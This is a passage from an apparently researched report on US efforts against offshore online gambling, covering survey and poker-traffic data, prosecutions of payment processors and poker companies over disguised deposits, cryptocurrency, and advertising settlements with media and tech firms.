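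The Act might have helped to end the fad, which would weaken this objection. Online poker companies paid for much of the television coverage and advertising that made the game popular, and the largest of them had just left the country. The figures for high-school boys are a further complication, since their weekly card play hardly changed, falling from 6.6 to 5.5 percent. But card play in general declined so much that, on these figures alone, internet gambling could have fallen as it did without the payment provisions.

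Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Internet Gambling Stays Low Among Youth Ages 14 to 22* (2008) found no real change among young males in playing cards for money online, either monthly or weekly. Their card play in general was also flat, but weekly sports betting rose from 5.0 to 9.7 percent. Annenberg also noted that those who still played online could get around the law by using third-party payment systems.

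The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Internet Gambling Grows Among Male Youth Ages 18 to 22* reports that monthly internet gambling among college-age men rose from 4.4 percent in 2008 to 16.0 percent in 2010, about twice the level before the Act. Romer now concluded that payment restrictions "are no longer a barrier to young people". Yet weekly internet gambling stayed at about 3 percent, roughly half its 2006 level.

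The restrictions may have deterred regular players, who have to move money often, more than occasional ones. Differences in wording could also explain the results, since the 2010 question concerned the use of internet gambling sites, while the 2008 release mostly described playing cards for money. Some respondents in 2010 named horse-racing sites, which were legal. Annenberg's releases also give percentages without sample sizes, and 3 percent of any ordinary survey sample is a small number of people. The 2010 result is good evidence that a young man who wanted to gamble online could do so, but weaker evidence of how many did so offshore.

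### Poker traffic before and after the indictments

PokerScout, which tracks online card rooms, counted people instead of web visits or survey answers. Its figures are the average number of people worldwide playing real-money poker cash games at any given moment. Fiedler's slides reproduce the figures for 2009 and 2010. Garcia (2011), in *Prosecutions turn online poker into a shaky bet*, obtained the April 2011 figures from PokerScout's owner, Dan Stewart. Card Player's *Smaller Online Poker Player Pools Show Global Market Slowdown* (2015) gives the later figures.

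| Date | Average players worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | 62,720 |
| May 2010 | 73,610 |
| April 2011, four days before the indictments | just over 77,000 |
| April 2011, four days after the indictments | just over 60,000 |
| April 2012 | about 52,000 |
| April 2013 | 51,677 |
| April 2015 | 41,139 |

Worldwide poker traffic was on average about 5 percent higher in April 2011 than in May 2010, which suggests that the banks' compliance deadline of June 2010 did not matter much to players. Growth in other countries could have hidden a small American decline, but probably not a large one, because Americans made up about a quarter of the world's players and losing half of them would have cut the total by around 12 percent. Comscore also found that Full Tilt's American audience doubled from 2.3 million in July 2010 to 4.7 million in October. The lack of a visible effect is not very surprising,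 since most large card issuers had already been blocking payments for years.

The federal indictments of 15 April 2011, which charged people behind the three biggest poker sites still serving Americans, immediately cut worldwide traffic by 22 percent. PokerStars lost 24 percent of its traffic, Full Tilt 49 percent and the network that included Absolute Poker 45 percent.

*The Market for Online Poker* (Fiedler and Wilcke, 2012) used Fiedler's Hamburg data from late 2009 and early 2010 to estimate that the United States had 1.43 million active players, 24 percent of the world total, and accounted for 27 percent of revenue. If Americans had a similar share of play in April 2011 and accounted for the whole fall in traffic, roughly 80 to 90 percent of American online poker stopped within days. This is an upper estimate, because some foreign players probably also left Full Tilt for fear of losing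 their money.

Some players found other sites. Vegas Inc. reported that traffic on the Merge Network, a group of smaller card rooms, rose by 77 percent in three weeks. Stewart described the gains at sites still open to Americans as meagre compared with the number of people who had stopped playing. The lost traffic did not come back over the following year. Card Player attributed the longer decline largely to the market splitting into separate national pools, especially the nearly closed American one.

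Payment blocking did not stop the players, but it pushed the operators into conduct that was much easier to prosecute than running a poker game. Prosecutors accused the poker companies of tricking and bribing banks into handling their payments. The companies would have had no reason to do that if banks had been willing to process gambling charges openly.

Estimates of the money at stake varied widely. Fiedler and Wilcke calculated that American players paid poker sites $973 million in 2010. They recorded cash games, but not tournaments, at five sites with about 65 percent of the market and extrapolated to the rest. *Poker, as a Game of Skill, Is Beyond Reach of Gaming Laws* (Ifrah Law, 2010) cites a consultant's estimate of $1.4 billion, taken from The Economist. The research firm Gambling Compliance told Garcia that the market was worth $4 billion to $6 billion. Fiedler and Wilcke's estimate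 has the clearest method. For the others to be right, tournaments and unobserved sites would have to account for a large difference.

### How much Americans gamble offshore today

The disagreement has since grown. In November 2026 the consultancy Regulus Partners estimated that Americans lost $8.8 billion to unlicensed online operators in 2025, or 23 percent of all online gambling spending, and would lose about $9.0 billion in 2026. The World Gaming and Betting Alliance, a group of licensed operators and trade associations, paid for the study (Walsh 2026, *WGBA Report Puts Illegal Online Gambling At $14bn Across Six Markets*). The estimate leaves out prediction markets, daily fantasy sports and sweepstakes casinos, and Regulus thinks its method probably understates the total.

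Gaming Compliance International, a market-intelligence firm, estimated $97.4 billion for the same year, up from $67.1 billion in 2024. According to *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says*, the firm's estimate gives unregulated operators 77 percent of the online market. Its client, the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, has an interest of its own. The campaign argues, at length in its *CFG USA National 2025 First Half Special Briefing on Online Gaming* (2026), that legalising online gambling increases consumers' losses without driving out illegal operators. Yield Sec, which Gaming Compliance International has since bought, produced earlier estimates for the campaign.

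These two estimates differ by a factor of 11, and almost all of the difference is in the illegal market. Regulus's percentages imply a legal online market of about $29 billion, while Gaming Compliance International puts it at $28.3 billion. There is little room for disagreement about the legal market because licensed companies report their revenue to state regulators, whereas offshore companies don't report to anyone in the United States. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for tens of billions of dollars.

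The larger figure deserves more scepticism. It implies that each of roughly 265 million American adults loses about $370, more than three times what they lose on legal sites, even though legal sites advertise everywhere. Gaming Compliance International has also been careless with comparisons. In *The Trillion Dollar Problem* (2026), it added up $5.9 trillion of bets at unregulated sites worldwide and called the result the world's third-largest economy. But a gambler who deposits $100 and keeps betting her winnings can easily stake $1,000 before the money is gone, so total bets can count the same dollar ten times, which national income does not.

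The American Gaming Association (AGA), which represents the casino and betting industry, used a more conventional method for sports betting. According to SoloAzar's *New AGA data highlights persistent impact of illegal gambling in US industry*, its contractor, The Innovation Group, surveyed 2,454 adults about their legal and illegal gambling over the past year and combined their answers with public data on the legal market. The AGA concluded that Americans bet about $84 billion with illegal bookmakers in a year and lost $5 billion of it, Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* reports. The $84 billion includes bets with local bookies who don't operate online. The illegal share of sports betting revenue had fallen from 36 percent in 2022 to 24 percent.

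Such a survey depends on people admitting to illegal bets, remembering how much they staked and knowing whether a website is licensed. Two AGA members did not seem to believe the result. *Completely Made Up Numbers* (Pempus, 2025) reports that the owner of the bookmaker Circa told a licensing hearing in Missouri that legal bookmakers took only a quarter of sports bets, and that an executive of Churchill Downs put the offshore share of revenue at 74 percent. Nigel Eccles, a former chief executive of the betting company FanDuel, used the phrase in the title to describe the industry's estimates.

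Almost everyone who pays for these numbers benefits when they are large. Licensed operators use them to ask for tougher enforcement, lower taxes or permission to operate in more states. This makes the falling share reported by the AGA slightly more credible, though a trade body also has a motive to show that legalisation works. *Incentive-Compatible Solutions to Illicit Online Activity*, published by ICLE, cites a survey with a narrower aim by Covers, a website that compares bookmakers. About a third of the 5,100 sports bettors surveyed in states with legal betting said they had used at least one offshore site, which supports the view that these sites remain easy to use.

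These data do not show whether offshore gambling has grown since the 2006 Act. Americans spent about $6.5 billion on online gambling in 2005 (around $10.7 billion in 2025 prices), nearly all of it offshore. Offshore spending has since fallen slightly in real terms by Regulus's estimate, but grown about ninefold by Gaming Compliance International's. In either case, payment rules were only one of several influences, because dozens of states have legalised online betting since 2018 and many offshore sites now take cryptocurrency.

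### Canada as a rough comparison

Congress applied the Act to every state at once, so there is no group of similar Americans outside the law to compare with those subject to it. The nearest substitute in the Hamburg data is Canada, which had no comparable payment law. Fiedler counted 345,971 active online poker players there in 2009 and 2010, about a quarter of the American number, though Canada had only about a ninth of the population. Canadians were therefore about twice as likely to play, and they also spent about twice as much per head.

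If Americans would otherwise have played as much as Canadians, American policy had roughly halved online poker in the US by early 2010. Regulation GG could explain little of that drop, because its compliance deadline was still months away. But Canadians may have played more than Americans before 2006 too, and the Hamburg records can't rule that out because they begin in 2009.

Without a better comparison, most of the evidence about what caused the declines comes from timing. American use fell quickly in October 2006 and again in April 2011, both times after large operators had closed their American business under legal threat. There was no comparable fall after June 2010, when banks were required to start blocking payments. Payment blocking may still have kept some casual gamblers away throughout the period and made offshore sites more expensive to run and use. Traffic counts and surveys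 cannot separate those gradual effects from the end of a poker craze.

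## Court records on disguised payments and the prosecution of processors

Traffic counts show that Americans kept playing on offshore sites after 2006, but not how they got money to sites that most banks refused to pay. The best evidence of how they did so comes from cases that American prosecutors brought against payment firms and poker companies from 2007 onwards. Prosecutors wrote most of the surviving documents, and all eleven people charged in the largest case pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the evidence against them. They often admitted to less than prosecutors had alleged.

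### Neteller and the e-wallets

When card issuers began declining gambling charges, gamblers turned to PayPal and other e-wallets, online accounts that customers fund from their banks and use to pay other sites. Neteller, a company on the Isle of Man, made gambling payments its main business.

Stephen Lawrence and John Lefebvre began developing Neteller's payment system in 1999. Neteller and its predecessors processed more than $10 billion in gambling-related payments for American customers, which consistently brought in about three-quarters or more of annual profits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Isle of Man-Based Internet Payment Company Neteller PLC Admits Criminal Wrongdoing* (2007). When the company listed its shares in London in 2004, it acknowledged in its prospectus that its conduct broke American law. The stock market still valued it at about $2 billion in September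 2005.

US authorities arrested both founders of Neteller in January 2007, three months after the 2006 Act became law, and the company's American gambling business ended that month. Prosecutors charged the company only under laws older than the Act, so they could have brought the case years earlier. Those laws were the Wire Act and the bans on running illegal gambling businesses, laundering money and transmitting money without a licence.

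Lawrence pleaded guilty on 29 June 2007 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Neteller Founder Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Promote Illegal Internet Gambling Businesses*, 2007), and Lefebvre followed in July. They agreed to forfeit $100 million of their own money. The company signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed charges but would drop them if the company kept its promises for two years. It forfeited $136 million, agreed to keep out of illegal American gambling and accepted an outside monitor for at least eighteen months. It also admitted that it had knowingly promoted illegal gambling and that, to avoid detection, it had operated in the United States through companies it controlled but did not own.

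Neteller promised to return about $94 million to its American customers, but there was some confusion at the time about where the money would come from. The Register (2007) counted about $60 million of frozen customer funds as part of the $136 million, and expected customers to get it back by 30 July. Card Player's *NETELLER Resolves Investigation With U.S. Government* pointed out contradictions between the statements from Neteller and the prosecutors. Neteller's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, however, credited towards the forfeiture the $55 million to $60 million that the government had already seized, so the refunds had to come from other money. Prosecutors said that Neteller was holding the $94 million in a foreign bank account.

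A foreign e-wallet also needs a link to the American banking system, and prosecutors pursued one of the firms that supplied it, a Nevada company called Electronic Clearing House that transferred money for several e-wallets. In March 2007 the company reached a non-prosecution agreement under which it paid $2.3 million to give up any benefit it had received from online gambling (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement With Electronic Clearing House, Inc*, 2007).

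Neteller is the clearest success for enforcement in these records. It was a large firm that operated openly, its founders were people American agents could arrest, and it stopped processing American gambling payments almost at once. But within a few months, the poker companies that had stayed in the American market were using smaller processors that were much harder to detect.

### Sham florists and golf shops

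PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker kept taking American players after the listed companies left. In October 2006 Absolute Poker announced that its payments went through an international banking system "which the U.S. Congress has no control over". The U.S. Department of Justice quoted this in its civil *Verified First Amended Complaint* of September 2011, which gives the fullest account of how the three companies allegedly collected their money.

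One method was to disguise card charges. Full Tilt and Absolute Poker allegedly set up sham online florists and pet-supply shops, which opened merchant accounts with banks outside the United States and submitted poker deposits without the gambling code, 7995. Card issuers that blocked that code would approve the deposits as ordinary purchases. The card networks often detected the sham shops and cut them off, so the companies kept others in reserve. Absolute Poker had about twenty in use in autumn 2007, according to one of its own documents.

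Prosecutors also described prepaid cards that a customer could load from her credit card without triggering the gambling code. Customers used them almost exclusively to pay gambling sites. The poker companies arranged for fake websites and consumer reviews to make the cards seem to have another purpose.

Card payments were unreliable because the networks kept finding these schemes, and the companies relied increasingly on e-checks. An e-check is a debit through the automated clearing house, so it carries no merchant category code. However, collecting the money required an account at an American bank, and hardly any bank would knowingly open one for a poker site. The companies therefore hired processors to open accounts in the names of other businesses, and paid the processors well above the usual fee.

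The processors allegedly created dozens of online shops that claimed to sell clothing, jewellery, golf clubs and bicycles. In 2009 some of them told Citibank, Wells Fargo and other banks that poker deposits were payments to Green2YourGreen, a company they said sold environmentally friendly household products through its own customers. Its website carried testimonials about green living.

U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor For Internet Poker Companies Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2012) describes the role of Ryan Lang, a middleman who introduced the companies to one e-check processor after another from at least 2007 until May 2010. They needed a steady supply, because most of the channels that prosecutors identified did not last long:

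| Channel | Period | Amount alleged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intabill, an Australian processor | mid-2007 to March 2009 | at least $543 million | The poker companies left, partly because it owed them tens of millions |
| A processor in Arizona | December 2008 to June 2009 | more than $100 million | The government seized its accounts |
| Green2YourGreen | June to August 2009 | not stated | Banks found out and closed the accounts |
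| An account at Fifth Third Bank | August to September 2009 | not stated | The bank froze the money |
| SunFirst Bank, Utah | December 2009 to November 2010 | more than $200 million | A federal regulator ordered it to stop |

During 2009 the authorities and the larger banks were closing new channels within months. The complaint lists about $23 million that the government seized from processors' accounts between August 2009 and July 2010. That is small compared with the sums in the table, but when an account was lost, the poker companies also had to find another processor and another bank, and many of the available processors were untrustworthy. The companies had already sued one processor, Chad Elie, for allegedly stealing $4 million. They went back to him in late 2009 after he agreed to repay some of it.

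### SunFirst and the failing banks

By then the heads of PokerStars and Full Tilt wanted processors who would tell banks the truth where possible. They called this "transparent processing", though prosecutors alleged that some payments were still disguised. Elie looked for small banks that were short of money and might accept poker payments in return for an investment.

SunFirst, a bank in St George, Utah, was one of them. In September 2009 its vice-chairman, John Campos, received a proposal for a $10 million investment that would make a payment processor the bank's largest owner. The bank's lawyer warned him that processing payments for an illegal business could lead to prosecution or the loss of the money. Campos went ahead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Bank Official Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2012). Elie and a partner initially invested about $3.4 million.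 The bank processed more than $200 million of poker payments in eleven months and earned about $1.6 million in fees, or about 0.8 percent of the payments. Campos also asked for a $20,000 "bonus", payable to a company he controlled.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures and supervises American banks, ordered SunFirst to stop in November 2010. A year later regulators closed the bank because it had too little capital. Elie made similar offers to two other failing banks, All American Bank and New City Bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor For Internet Poker Companies Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2012), and regulators later closed both banks.

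SunFirst continued to process poker payments for five months after Regulation GG's compliance deadline, which exposed a weakness in the rule that better codes could not fix. The rule relies on the bank that holds the account to block e-checks, and this works only if the bank values its licence more than the fees. A failing bank has little to lose. The United States had thousands of banks, and the poker companies needed only a few. One of Elie's associates hoped to buy into "a grand total of 3 or 4" banks.

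### Phantom deposits at Full Tilt

The pressure on processors eventually made it hard for poker sites to collect money from Americans. An informant for the prosecutors opened accounts at the sites and made small deposits from a bank account in Manhattan. The informant's 51 recorded deposits at Full Tilt between March and November 2010 all went through, including 33 made after banks had to comply with Regulation GG in June. Between January and March 2011 the informant tried 30 more, and the complaint lists every one as "not processed".

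From about August 2010, Full Tilt often had no processor that could take money from American bank accounts. It hid this from its players and credited their deposits anyway, so they bet, won and lost about $130 million that the company had never collected. Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Full-Tilt Poker CEO Pleads Guilty And Is Sentenced* that Raymond Bitar, the chief executive, arranged this because closing the American business would probably have revealed that the company held less than half of what it owed its players.

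Comscore found that Full Tilt's American audience doubled between July and October 2010, while the company was losing its ability to collect deposits. The audience figures therefore did not show that enforcement was working. If Full Tilt had refused deposits it could not collect, its traffic might have fallen well before the indictments, mostly because of seizures, investigations and an order from a bank regulator rather than code-based blocking.

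### The 2011 indictments and what followed

On 15 April 2011 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against eleven people: founders and executives of the three poker companies, four payment processors or middlemen, and Campos. The court froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government seized five web addresses (U.S. Department of Justice, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies*, 2011). Prosecutors sought at least $3 billion, which they divided in the amended complaint into $1.5 billion from PokerStars, $1 billion from Full Tilt and $500 million from Absolute Poker.

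The charges included violations of the 2006 Act for taking the bets, each with a maximum of five years in prison. They also included conspiracy to commit bank and wire fraud for disguising the payments, which carried up to thirty years.

PokerStars asked the court to dismiss the civil case but settled in July 2012. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement* (2012) reports that PokerStars forfeited $547 million to the government and took on about $184 million that Full Tilt owed to players outside the United States. Full Tilt forfeited nearly all its assets, which PokerStars then acquired. Absolute Poker agreed to forfeit all its assets. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing, so the settlements do not prove the allegations.

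The guilty pleas are better evidence. They differ a good deal in what each person admitted:

| Defendant | Offence admitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John Campos, SunFirst | Causing an insured bank to accept illegal gambling money | Three months in prison and a permanent ban from banking |
| Chad Elie, processor | Conspiring to commit bank fraud and run illegal gambling businesses | Five months in prison; forfeited $500,000 |
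| Raymond Bitar, Full Tilt | Unlawful internet gambling; conspiring to commit bank and wire fraud | Time served, because of severe heart disease; forfeited $40 million |
| Isai Scheinberg, PokerStars | Running an illegal gambling business | No further prison time; fined $30,000 |

Lang also pleaded guilty to fraud, money laundering and gambling offences. His plea and those of Elie and Bitar establish the central claim, that processors deceived banks on behalf of poker sites, about as well as is possible without a trial. The evidence that PokerStars' founder, Scheinberg, directed the deception is weaker. Swiss police arrested him in 2019, and the following year he pleaded guilty to a single gambling count, which did not include bank fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *PokerStars Founder Pleads Guilty* records that he admitted knowing that his business broke New York law and that the US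 government considered it illegal.

The prison terms were short for the amounts involved. Campos pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour and got three months, a sentence Judge Lewis Kaplan himself called "extremely lenient" (Associated Press, *Ex-Utah exec gets 3 months in NY poker case*). Kaplan was harder on the people who ran the payments. He rejected a recommendation of probation for Elie, saying Elie had played "catch me if you can" with the government (Neumeister, 2012, *NY judge gives poker money man jail for bank fraud*). Brent Beckley, Absolute Poker's former head of payment processing, got a year and two months (Associated Press, 2012, *NY judge sentences online poker worker to prison*). The case was nearly a decade old when Scheinberg came to court, and Kaplan let him off with a fine (Brush, 2020, *PokerStars Founder Avoids More Jail Time After Plea*).

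### Why the codes failed and what exposed the disguise

Transaction laundering defeats a code-based check because the check relies on information supplied by the people it is meant to catch. An issuer that declines every charge coded 7995 stops only the casinos that code their charges honestly. The informant made four deposits at Full Tilt by Visa card between March and May 2010, long after most large issuers had begun blocking gambling charges, and all four went through. Four deposits by one customer can't establish a success rate, but they show that a determined player could still use a card.

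Evidence from outside the payment message exposed disguised payments, and some of it came from customers. PokerStars deposits could appear on bank statements under thirty or more names at once, and staff complained in a 2009 document that players were telling their banks they had never bought anything from a bicycle shop. The banks then reversed the payments, which put the processor's account at risk. In March 2009 two gamblers emailed the customer service addresses of a clothing shop and a golf shop about items they wanted to buy, and PokerStars employees answered.

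Bank staff also noticed suspicious transactions. When an employee at one bank questioned Elie about his, he delayed discovery by denying that they had anything to do with gambling. Citibank and Wells Fargo, by contrast, worked out what Green2YourGreen was within about three months. An unusual volume of payments can also be a clue. SunFirst was handling around $18 million of poker money a month while it struggled to find capital, though prosecutors did not say what prompted the regulator to intervene.

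The informant's withdrawals were as useful as the deposits. A test deposit identifies the account that collects a site's money, and a withdrawal can identify a separate account that pays it out. In August 2010, both PokerStars and Full Tilt paid out with cheques from TLC Global, a company with no obvious connection to gambling. If two rival sites use the same account, investigators have also found a shared supplier.

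Prosecutors also got help from an insider, Daniel Tzvetkoff, who ran Intabill, a processor that had handled over $500 million for the poker companies. American agents arrested him at a Las Vegas casino in April 2010, and he pleaded guilty that August. He cooperated in the investigation that led to charges against the owners of the three companies and received no further prison time, according to News Sniffer's *Australian man avoids jail in US in illegal gambling sentencing*. He forfeited $13 million. His help may have been more useful than any monitoring system, but prosecutors first had to catch him in a country where they could arrest him.

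These cases took agents, informants and years of work, while a new sham shop needed little more than a website and a bank account. Investigation worked best against services that were slow to replace. When the card networks closed one fake florist, another would open, but when SunFirst stopped processing payments, the gambling companies had to find another bank willing to take the same risk.

Court records are a poor guide to how much disguised money got through, because they cover only the people who were caught. The three channels with stated totals carried at least $843 million between mid-2007 and late 2010. Prosecutors estimated that the poker companies kept at least a third of gamblers' deposits as revenue. If Fiedler and Wilcke were right that Americans paid poker sites $973 million in 2010, their deposits that year could have reached $2.9 billion. Most of the money must have passed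 through channels for which prosecutors gave no total. Some processors probably went undetected, and their methods may have been better than those in the records. The records also can't show how many gamblers gave up when a card failed, because abandoned payments were not prosecuted.

### Florida's lawsuit and cryptocurrency

Payment companies again faced legal action over gambling in August 2026, when a casino lawsuit in Florida named five of them as defendants. Lucy (2026) reported in *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit* that the case could set a precedent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, and for the financial firms that work with them. The 2006 Act protects payment firms that refuse gambling transactions. A ruling against the five companies would make it riskier to accept such transactions, including where the law on what counts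 as gambling is unsettled.

Such a lawsuit can reach only payments that pass through a company, and cryptocurrency can remove most of the companies involved. A gambler buys coins from an exchange, a business that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and sends them to an address that the casino controls. Her bank sees a payment to the exchange, much as it once saw a payment to Neteller. After that, the casino needs neither an acquirer to assign a code nor an American bank to hold an account. The poker companies needed such accounts to collect e-checks. The government seized accounts of this kind in 2009, and a regulator shut down others at SunFirst.

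The exchange is still an intermediary, and it can see where its customers send their coins. An investigator could also make a test deposit and trace the money from the casino's address on a public ledger such as Bitcoin's. But a casino can create a new address for every customer at almost no cost. In 2009, by contrast, a poker company that lost a payment channel had to find a new processor, invent a business and persuade a bank to open an account.

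The poker prosecutions cannot show how many gamblers will pay with cryptocurrency, because Bitcoin was barely two years old when the indictments were unsealed. Many offshore sites now accept cryptocurrency, but that does not establish how much money players send through it. Some players will be put off by having to open an exchange account or by the risk that the coins lose value before they cash out. When players do use cryptocurrency, the casino no longer needs the American bank account on which the e-check cases depended.

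## Advertising bans and what search engines and ad networks stopped

Blocking a payment interrupts a bet that someone has already decided to make. American prosecutors also tried to stop offshore casinos from finding customers by pursuing the companies that carried their advertisements. They began in 2003, before the 2006 Act, and relied on older criminal law because no federal statute specifically banned advertising for online gambling.

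### The letter, the subpoenas and the seizure

In June 2003 the Justice Department wrote to four trade groups for broadcasters, magazines and newspapers. It told them to warn their members that running ads for offshore casinos could be aiding and abetting a crime (Frese, 2005, *Rolling the Dice*). The department said that broadcasters presumably "would not run advertisements for illegal narcotics sales" (quoted in Benton Institute, *TV Helped Drive Traffic to Online Poker Websites, Irking Justice Department*).

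That autumn a federal grand jury in St Louis subpoenaed media outlets, websites and public relations firms. The subpoenas covered the companies' advertising deals and any notes or letters about whether the ads were legal, according to Walters, in *Advertising Liability in the Online Gambling Industry*. Walters, a lawyer for gambling businesses, thought the department wanted to intimidate the media. The notes could also serve as evidence, because a company aids a crime only if it does so wilfully, and a memo from its own lawyers could show that it acted knowingly.

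Prosecutors then targeted the money paid for advertising. In October 2003 a Costa Rican company, Tropical Paradise, paid Discovery Communications to advertise ParadisePoker.com during the Travel Channel's *World Poker Tour*. US marshals seized $3.2 million of that money in April 2004, and Discovery stopped taking casino ads. *U.S. Authorities Seize Advertising Funds for Overseas Online Casinos* (Zagaris, 2004) reports that Tropical Paradise sued Discovery for $3.25 million, so Discovery risked losing the same money twice.

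Other companies stopped taking gambling ads without waiting for a seizure. The broadcasters Infinity and Clear Channel stopped in autumn 2003, Google and Yahoo in April 2004, and the video game company Electronic Arts that June. Yahoo blamed "a lack of clarity in the environment". Google later said that the ads had been "a very small part of our AdWords business", according to ABC News' *Microsoft, Google, Yahoo Settle Gambling Charges*. Like Citibank in 2002, these companies gave up a minor line of business rather than test an uncertain legal threat.

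### The aiding-and-abetting theory

Under federal law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. To convict a broadcaster, prosecutors would normally have had to prove that the casino had committed a crime and that the broadcaster had wilfully helped. Walters thought both points were doubtful. Whether the casino had committed a crime depended mainly on the Wire Act, which a federal appeals court had limited to sports betting in 2002. Courts had also rarely found that advertising alone was enough to prove wilful help.

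A broadcaster could also have invoked the First Amendment, which gives advertising some protection. Under the Supreme Court's test, the government can restrict ads for a lawful activity only if it has a substantial interest in doing so and the restriction directly advances that interest and goes no further than necessary. Frese, then a law student, concluded that the government could ban ads for online sports betting, which was illegal, but not ads for online casinos.

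Casino City, a Louisiana company that published gambling news and sold ads to offshore casinos, asked a court to settle the matter in August 2004. It took no bets, but A&E Television Networks had cancelled a joint promotion because Casino City's home page linked to gambling sites. The court dismissed the case in February 2005 because Casino City had not received the department's letter and did not claim to be under investigation. The judge added that the First Amendment would not have protected its ads. Casino City dropped its appeal in January 2006, according to the law firm K&LNG's alert *Advertising and Internet Gambling in the U.S* (2006). Large media companies that had received subpoenas had a stronger basis for suing, but Walters pointed out that they could replace casino ads with others and had a lot to lose from a legal fight.

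### The settlements

Three days after Casino City asked to withdraw its appeal, prosecutors in St Louis announced a $7.2 million settlement with The Sporting News, which had run gambling ads in its magazine, on its website and on its radio stations. K&LNG quotes the agreement, which describes the forfeited money as coming from "aiding and abetting offshore gambling enterprises". Catherine Hanaway, the US attorney in St Louis, confirmed the total in testimony to Congress in November 2007.

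Hanaway said the ads had continued for more than six months after the 2003 letter. Salter (2006) reported for the Associated Press that the company said it had stopped when it was first notified. Both statements could be true, because the department had written to the magazine publishers' trade association, and the company may not have heard of the letter until later.

In July 2006 prosecutors brought criminal charges against firms that had helped to promote the bookmaker BetOnSports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Crackdown on Online Gambling Presents Continued Risks for Media* (2006) warned media companies that they might be prosecuted too. Microsoft, Google and Yahoo faced only civil claims, which they settled on 19 December 2007 for a combined $31.5 million. *Microsoft to Pay $21 Million to Settle Gambling Charges* (Mark, 2007) reports that the claims covered payments from gambling sites between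 1997 and June 2007. The companies neither admitted nor contested the claims.

The table combines Salter's figures for the earlier cases with the breakdown in MediaPost's *Yahoo, Microsoft, Google Settle With Feds For Gambling Ads*.

| Company | Year | Total | Paid to the government | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2004 | $6 million | $6 million | – |
| Three St Louis radio stations | 2004 | $158,000 | $158,000 | – |
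| The Sporting News | 2006 | $7.2 million | $4.2 million | $3 million of anti-gambling ads |
| Microsoft | 2007 | $21 million | $4.5 million | $9 million of anti-gambling ads; $7.5 million to a children's charity |
| Yahoo | 2007 | $7.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million of anti-gambling ads |
| Google | 2007 | $3 million | $3 million | – |

The government received about $21 million of the $45 million total. Most of the rest was advertising space, which probably cost the companies less than its stated value. Neteller alone forfeited $136 million in 2007.

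The Justice Department based the 2007 settlements on the Wire Act, federal taxes on betting, and "various states' statutes and municipal laws prohibiting gambling". Rose (2008), in *Prosecutors Claim Internet Gaming Ads Violate Local Laws*, quotes the department's announcement and objects that the local laws are extremely broad. For instance, a Georgia statute makes it a crime to advertise any scheme for commercial gambling, which could cover ads for a licensed casino in another state.

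Missourinet (2007) reported that Hanaway expected the deal with the three technology companies to hurt online gambling by cutting off much of its advertising. But Google and Yahoo had stopped selling the ads in 2004, and the industry had kept growing. Frese cites a figure of a little over $6 billion for its worldwide revenue in 2003, and PartyGaming's estimate for 2005 was about twice that. The two estimates may not be fully comparable, and revenue might have grown even faster with search ads, but losing those ads clearly did not do severe damage to the business.

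Enforcement was also patchy. In January 2006 a billboard in Times Square advertised Super Bowl betting at Sportsbook.com, although nobody disputed that the Wire Act covered sports betting.

### The ".net" sites

Poker companies kept their names on American television by advertising a legal product. PartyPoker took real bets at PartyPoker.com and had a free site at PartyPoker.net. Some of the companies' ads during televised tournaments mentioned only the ".net" address, according to *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act* (Rose, 2006).

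These ads avoided the aiding-and-abetting theory because nobody bet money at the free sites, so there was no crime for the broadcaster to aid. But viewers still learned the brand and could practise the game for free, then change three letters in the address when they wanted to play for money. Laffey calls the free sites "so-called educational" and says they let gambling companies promote their names despite the advertising restrictions.

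The ".net" ads were accurate, whereas a sham florist had to lie about what it sold. A broadcaster could watch a ".net" ad, visit the site and find nothing illegal in either. To refuse the ad, the broadcaster had to consider what else the company sold under the same name.

After PartyPoker stopped taking Americans' bets in 2006, it had little reason to advertise either site to them, but its privately owned rivals did. Rose guessed that most American poker tournaments would refuse even ".net" ads until they missed the revenue enough to realize that the ads were legal.

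### Affiliates and search results

A casino can also attract customers without buying advertisements by paying affiliates, which are websites that send it customers in return for a commission, often a share of what those customers lose. An affiliate might publish casino reviews or betting tips. If a search engine ranks its pages highly for "online poker", readers can find them without anyone paying the search engine.

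Google and Yahoo's 2004 decision covered only the ads they sold, so it did not remove casinos and affiliates from ordinary search results. The 2006 Act allows court orders against individual links, but this remedy is slow because an affiliate can cheaply set up another site.

In October 2026 Denmark's government revived a proposal to ban revenue-share deals with affiliates and further restrict gambling advertising, according to *Danish gambling amendments submitted to parliament* (Mamudi, 2026). An affiliate that receives a share of losses earns most from the people who lose most, so a ban would weaken its incentive to seek them out. But unlicensed casinos abroad could keep paying these commissions to affiliates outside Denmark.

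### Complaints about Meta and Google

European disputes over illegal gambling ads now centre on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. VNLOK, the trade body for licensed online gambling companies in the Netherlands, flags such ads to Meta. In May 2026 Meta removed 11 percent of the ads that VNLOK had flagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Removed Just 11 Per Cent of Illegal Gambling Ads in May* (2026).

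That figure covers one complainant in one month. VNLOK chose which ads to flag, its members compete with the casinos behind those ads, and Meta may have considered some of the ads lawful. The figure also leaves out any ads that Meta rejected before VNLOK could see them. A better study would take a random sample of gambling ads, check each advertiser against the regulator's list of licences, report the ads and count how many were still running a week later.

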